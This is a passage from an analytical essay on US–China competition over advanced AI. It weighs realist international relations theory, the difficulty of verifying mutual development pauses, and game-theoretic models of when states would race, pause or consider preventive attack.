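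| Only the United States | 2 generations | 3 generations |
| Both | 2 generations | 1 generation |

If only the United States waits, China catches up after about six months and then takes the lead. That would ease China's fear of American dominance, but the United States would become the declining state, with a motive to attack or, more likely, to stop waiting. China could foresee this, so it would have little reason to expect the wait to last. If both countries wait, the United States stays ahead and both advance at half the pace.

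Even a wait that both sides observe could sometimes make an attack more likely. Suppose a threatened state needs six months to notice an intelligence explosion and three more to prepare an attack. An explosion that took eight months would be over before the state could attack. Two waits of 90 days would stretch the explosion to about 14 months, long enough for an attack. The state could also respond peacefully in that time if it could copy or counter the technology within six months of noticing, but if it needed two years, attack would be its only remedy. Slowing the race therefore helps most when the rivals are already close.

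A joint wait also requires each side to know that the other is waiting. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained why this is often impossible even when both sides would benefit from a limit. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help their government attack or outcompete the state they are inspecting. An agreement works only if inspections can reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing more than the inspected state can safely disclose.

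Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues that AI is hard to inspect without exposing other secrets. An inspector can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about the country's tanks or aircraft, because nuclear technology is fairly separate from the rest of the economy. But an inspector who examines a leading AI model's algorithms and training data may learn commercial secrets and weaknesses in the weapons that use it. Vaynman and Volpe call this problem a "dead zone" for arms control.

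A wait before using a new model for AI research would be particularly hard to verify. Counting data centres would not be enough, because the same computers could be serving customers or designing a successor. Inspectors would also have to detect violations quickly. If they needed four months to detect a violation of a 90-day wait, the violator would already have gained what it wanted.

Hendrycks and Khoja are more hopeful, and cite early work on checking where chips are and on using AI to help inspect data centres. An automated inspector that reported only whether a state had broken the rule could reveal less than a human inspector, provided both sides trusted it. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI visibly separate from civilian AI, for example by running it on different hardware. They note that missiles and space rockets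 became easier to tell apart once governments moved missiles into underground silos. But this separation would not show how fast AI research was going, since a civilian laboratory could conduct that research.

If inspectors found a violation, someone would still have to act on it. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt without a way to stop cheating. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on advanced AI development whose members would be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike. Milder penalties, such as cutting off the supply of chips, could enforce a short pause if the violator still depended on foreign suppliers, but they would do little to a state that already had enough chips to finish its next model.

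## Arguments for and against analysing AI competition with realist models

Most of these proposals assume that the United States and China are rivals, that neither can trust the other, and that no one can enforce an agreement between them. Critics have challenged nearly every part of this realist picture. If they are right, a government that plans for a race could help start one.

### Why realism seems to fit

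No authority can compel the United States or China to stop building an AI system, or punish either for breaking a promise to stop. The two countries also compete over Taiwan, trade and military power in the western Pacific, so each would worry about the other's strength even without AI.

Intentions can change quickly. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required AI developers to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A Chinese official who had taken the order as evidence of lasting American caution would have been proved wrong within 15 months.

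Many powerful Americans already speak of an AI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In September 2026, while the head of Anthropic was calling for a slowdown, Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Analysts can use realist assumptions without predicting war. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* describes two hypothetical countries, a Hegemon and a Challenger, that both seek AGI and care about relative power in the way Mearsheimer describes. It concludes that AGI would not greatly increase the probability of conflict, provided the AGI did what its owners wanted.

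### Offensive realism and the end of anarchy

Many people have called for AI that benefits everyone, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed that superintelligence should be developed only for the good of all humanity. Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* contrasts such hopes with the strong likelihood that states will use AI for war. An offensive realist would say that, under anarchy, a government may sincerely accept Bostrom's principle and still seek the technology for itself because it fears that a rival will not accept it.

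AI could also increase what a state stands to gain from winning the competition. Mearsheimer thinks that no state can dominate the whole world, mainly because projecting power across oceans is so hard, and that great powers therefore settle for dominating their own region. A state with superintelligence might not face that limit. Rendall and colleagues, citing Tinnirello, observe that such a state could replace anarchy with hierarchy.

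If the competition left one state in charge of the others, realism would explain the competition but not the world that followed, because the theory assumes that no authority stands above states. Waltz expects states to combine against any power that grows too strong. That is usually reassuring, but they can do so only if they have time and their combined strength is still enough to check that power.

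### Academic realism and "AGI realism"

In *V. Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner calls his position "AGI realism" and sets out its three tenets: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and the people building it must take its dangers seriously enough not to botch it. In an earlier chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that whoever leads will have a decisive military advantage. He thinks the United States needs a healthy lead so that it has time to make superintelligence safe and can then organise a regime to stop it spreading.

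Aschenbrenner's "AGI realism" differs from academic realism. Waltz and Mearsheimer try to explain how great powers behave, whoever governs them, whereas Aschenbrenner recommends a policy to the United States. His case also depends on the difference between democracy and dictatorship, which structural realism leaves out. A structural realist would expect Chinese leaders to fear an American monopoly on advanced AI just as Aschenbrenner fears a Chinese one, and to act to prevent it.

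Some of Aschenbrenner's critics make this realist point. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that he underestimates both the prospects for international collaboration and the risk that AGI would lead to nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues point out that his plan requires China not to attack before the United States reaches superintelligence. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its safety rules, or disarm it with acceptable losses.

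An American lead in AI may be hard to keep. A two-year scorecard (2026) of Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* grades three of its main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and the rest as undecided. The wrong one was that open-source models, which anyone can download, would fade. If other countries can download models nearly as good as the best, an American lead gives less leverage.

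### Companies as well as states

Realists usually treat a state as a single actor. *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer’s Offensive Realism* criticises the whole neorealist school for this. Waltz used his market analogy to justify the simplification.

Realist models treat each state as a single actor, a simplification that is unusually risky for AI. Private companies decide what to build and when to release it, and they often know more about their models than their governments do. Their interests can also lead governments to adopt policies that a realist would not expect. The United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, and it now allows Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that put winning the race first would be unlikely to let its companies sell a rival chips that could help it catch up.

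The best reply is that a state can take control when it decides that its security is at stake. Private firms built battleships before 1914, but the naval race is still seen as one between Britain and Germany. Governments can regulate AI companies, buy from them, restrict their exports or, in an emergency, take them over. This reply is convincing for a late stage of the competition, when leaders believe that AGI is close and decisive, but less so for the years before, when companies may have set the pace.

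Even at a late stage, the winner may be whoever controls the superintelligence rather than the state as a whole. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence that gave a country an advantage abroad would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to contain. Citizens and legislators might then have as much to fear from their own country's victory as from its defeat.

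The risk also grows with the number of developers. Suppose that five companies each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, even if both governments are cautious.

### A technology that has to spread

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that general-purpose technologies shift the balance of power towards countries that adopt them widely, and that wide adoption depends on having enough ordinary engineers and technicians. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States gained more by spreading machine-making skills across its industries.

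Suppose one country invents a technology three years before its rival but takes 15 years to adopt it fully, while the rival takes 8. If both adopt it at a steady pace, the first country reaches half of full adoption 7.5 years after inventing it, and the rival reaches that point 7 years after the first country's invention.

China may be following something like this strategy. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, cite evidence that the United States focuses more on building the most advanced models, and China on putting models to use.

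Ding's argument makes a sudden power shift look less likely, but it does not refute realism, since power transition theory has always been about slow economic growth. A realist could answer that superintelligence could be dangerous even with little adoption, especially in cyber operations. Ding's argument is therefore more persuasive about AI as it has developed so far than about the systems Aschenbrenner has in mind.

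### A capability that is hard to count

Paul Scharre, who writes on military technology, objected to the phrase "AI arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, and that military spending on it was far too small to resemble a traditional arms race. He was more worried that armed forces would rush poorly tested systems into service.

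Models in which each side responds to the size of the other's arsenal, as Britain did when it counted German battleships, are hard to apply to AI because nobody can say how much military power a new language model adds. But realists are interested in power, of which weapons are only one part, and most of them think uncertainty makes states more fearful. Rendall and colleagues add that two governments might each conclude that AI had given them an advantage, and go to war because both expected to win. So realism may still apply to AI competition, but its predictions would be much less precise.

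### Whether talk of a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if no race exists. It can make cooperation look naive and encourage developers to put speed before safety. They distinguished this danger from those of a real race and of somebody winning it.

In later work that Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, and others may be exaggerating. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government believes regulation would help China.

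Realists have a partial answer, because some of them study this problem. Jack Snyder has shown how groups with inside information and something to gain persuaded earlier governments that foreign threats were worse than they were. A realist can accept that Americans exaggerate China's ambitions and still think the rivalry is real. Better language could slow the competition but probably not end it. If all talk of an AI race stopped tomorrow, China would still claim Taiwan, and the United States would still have reasons to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

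Rendall and colleagues see no public signs that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first, nor do they see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. However, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The company's aims may differ from the government's.

A realist can reply that intentions change and that Chinese leaders may start to race once they see a reason to. This is true, but it makes the theory almost impossible to refute. If offensive realists are right that great powers rarely pass up a chance to dominate, China's apparent lack of urgency needs an explanation. The most likely one is that its leaders doubt that current AI will lead to superintelligence. Realism would then predict that China's behaviour would change sharply if those doubts disappeared, and people could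 check that prediction.

### How the payoffs decide the game

A different kind of objection to realist models is that a state may build a superintelligence it cannot control, in which case it gains nothing and its rival suffers too. How much this risk changes the competition depends on how likely and how harmful leaders think loss of control would be, and simple game-theoretic models can show at what levels the competition changes.

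In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by being selfish whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will help, and the rabbit if not. Players in a prisoner's dilemma will therefore break an agreement unless somebody enforces it, whereas players in a stag hunt only need enough confidence in each other.

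The game that Abraham and colleagues designed can be either. Two countries each choose whether to develop AGI carefully or to accelerate by neglecting safety. The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If they make the same choice, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance of being first falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as uncontrolled AI.

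Let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 0.25. Two careful countries can each expect (10 + 2) / 2, or 6. A country that accelerates alone expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − *c*, or 8 − *c*.

| This country | Its rival | Payoff if *c* is 1 | Payoff if *c* is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerates | Careful | 7 | 5 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 5 | 3 |
| Careful | Accelerates | 3 | 1 |

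When *c* is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 5, although each would get 6 if both were careful, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 3, a country whose rival is careful does better by being careful too, so the game is a stag hunt. The game changes from the first type to the second when *c* equals (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 2 here.

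Mistrust can still prevent cooperation in a stag hunt. When *c* is above 2, a country should be careful only if it thinks its rival will be careful with a probability above 2/*c*. This threshold falls from 67% when *c* is 3 to 20% when *c* is 10, so the two countries need less trust when the shared danger is worse.

Changing one assumption removes the problem of trust. In this game, a second country that accelerates adds no further danger. Suppose instead that it adds as much as the first, so that each country loses 2*c* when both accelerate. If *c* is 3, a country whose rival accelerates would get 0 by accelerating too and 1 by staying careful, so caution would be better whatever the rival did. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a change of this kind would alter the countries' strategies.

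### Fear of losing and fear of ruin

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that Washington and Beijing are in a "suicide region", where both know that the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first. On this view, the risk of losing control of AI does not prevent a race.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post from 2026, suggests why this may be too gloomy. In its model, a country that builds superintelligence and keeps control gains *W* at its rival's expense. If it loses control, both countries suffer a harm *D*. If neither builds it, nothing changes. A country whose rival will hold back should also hold back if the probability of losing control is greater than

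*W* / (*W* + *D*).

If ruin is as bad as victory is good, this figure is 50%. If ruin is nine times as bad, it is 10%. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both run AI companies, have given estimates at least that high. The formula leaves out the harm from losing the race because no country can lose if none of them race.

The more a country fears losing, the more it needs to trust its rival before holding back. Suppose that *W* is 1, *D* is 9 and the probability of losing control is 20%. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back once it is 44% confident that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 71% confident. A government that sees defeat as the end of its way of life may therefore race even when it would much prefer that nobody did.

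### What the published models find

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma if both think the advantage of being first outweighs the danger. They assume in their model that AGI is certain to arrive, that the two countries are alike and equally well informed, and that governments direct their companies.

The model also has a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If *c* is 1 and each country keeps to one pace throughout, careful development can last if it earns about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would when the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is 10%, or 1 more when the chance is 50%. Cooperation is therefore harder when AGI seems close. It may also be hard earlier, since companies that move fast tend to earn more.

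Root is more pessimistic about repetition. He starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country's best choice is to sabotage the other. Repeated play, "wonder weapons" and the possibility of striking first all make the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when he lets risks such as misuse accumulate over time. His model is the only one here that includes attack as an explicit choice, so it bears most directly on preventive war.

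Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) present the most hopeful result. They argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each state's own interest. Based partly on surveys of AI researchers, they assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states and shows how bad catastrophe has to be, as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely, before a state will pause.

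| What the winner gains | Uncertainty about the technology | To pause if the rival pauses | To pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Low | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Everything | Moderate | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 70% of the advantage | Low | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Pausing is easier when the loser keeps more, and when uncertainty makes a sprint less likely to succeed. It also depends on who is ahead. If one state in the first row instead has a 90% chance of winning when both pause, that leader will pause whatever its rival does once catastrophe is about as bad as victory is good. The follower will keep racing against a leader that has paused unless catastrophe is 3.7 times as bad as victory is good, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. An American lead could therefore make the United States more willing to pause but China less so.

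These results depend on the model's assumption that after both states pause, one of them still reaches superintelligence, without any risk. Such a pause would have to last long enough to solve the safety problem completely. A pause that left some of the danger, or that lasted indefinitely and gave up the benefits of superintelligence, would be less attractive.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes since 2023 show growing concern about losing control of AI. This is evidence of what experts and voters think, but the model depends on how national leaders weigh losing control against being defeated. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced it will pursue "global AI dominance" and has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would have the right goals.

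### Whether a realist should favour restraint

Whether a realist state would accelerate despite the risk of ruin depends on why it wants power. In the RAND game, a country that accelerates alone ends up 4 units ahead of its rival however large *c* is, because *c* lowers both countries' payoffs equally. A government that cared only about its relative position would accelerate even if the result ruined both countries. But Mearsheimer, like Waltz, holds that states put survival first and treats power as the means to it. On that view, a technology that could destroy its owner is a threat even when the owner is ahead.

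A realist who thinks loss of control is a serious danger should therefore want both countries to hold back, and Katzke and Futerman reach this conclusion from defensive realist assumptions. An offensive realist would want the same outcome but would be less confident of getting it, because no government can be sure what another intends. The case for restraint does not depend on friendship or shared values, but it does require each government to find out whether the other is holding back, so inspection is very important. CNAS expects the tension between rivalry and the need to coordinate to persist, and advises American policymakers to manage it instead of trying to resolve it.

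If the danger seems small, the same realist premises favour racing. Realism alone cannot determine which policy is right, because that also depends on how hard a superintelligence would be to control, which is outside the theory's scope. Two realists who agree about international politics could therefore give opposite advice if they disagree about the difficulty of control.

Loss of control can also make an attack more attractive. Suppose the rival in the RAND game has started to accelerate, and an attack would force it to be careful again but reduce the attacker's payoff by *k*. The attacker would get 6 − *k*, whereas joining the race would give it 6 − *c*. Attacking is better whenever *k* is less than *c*, so raising the shared danger *c* from 1 to 3 triples the largest loss a government would accept to stop its rival. The loss from a nuclear war would probably be far above that limit,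 but a government might expect the loss from sabotage to be below it.
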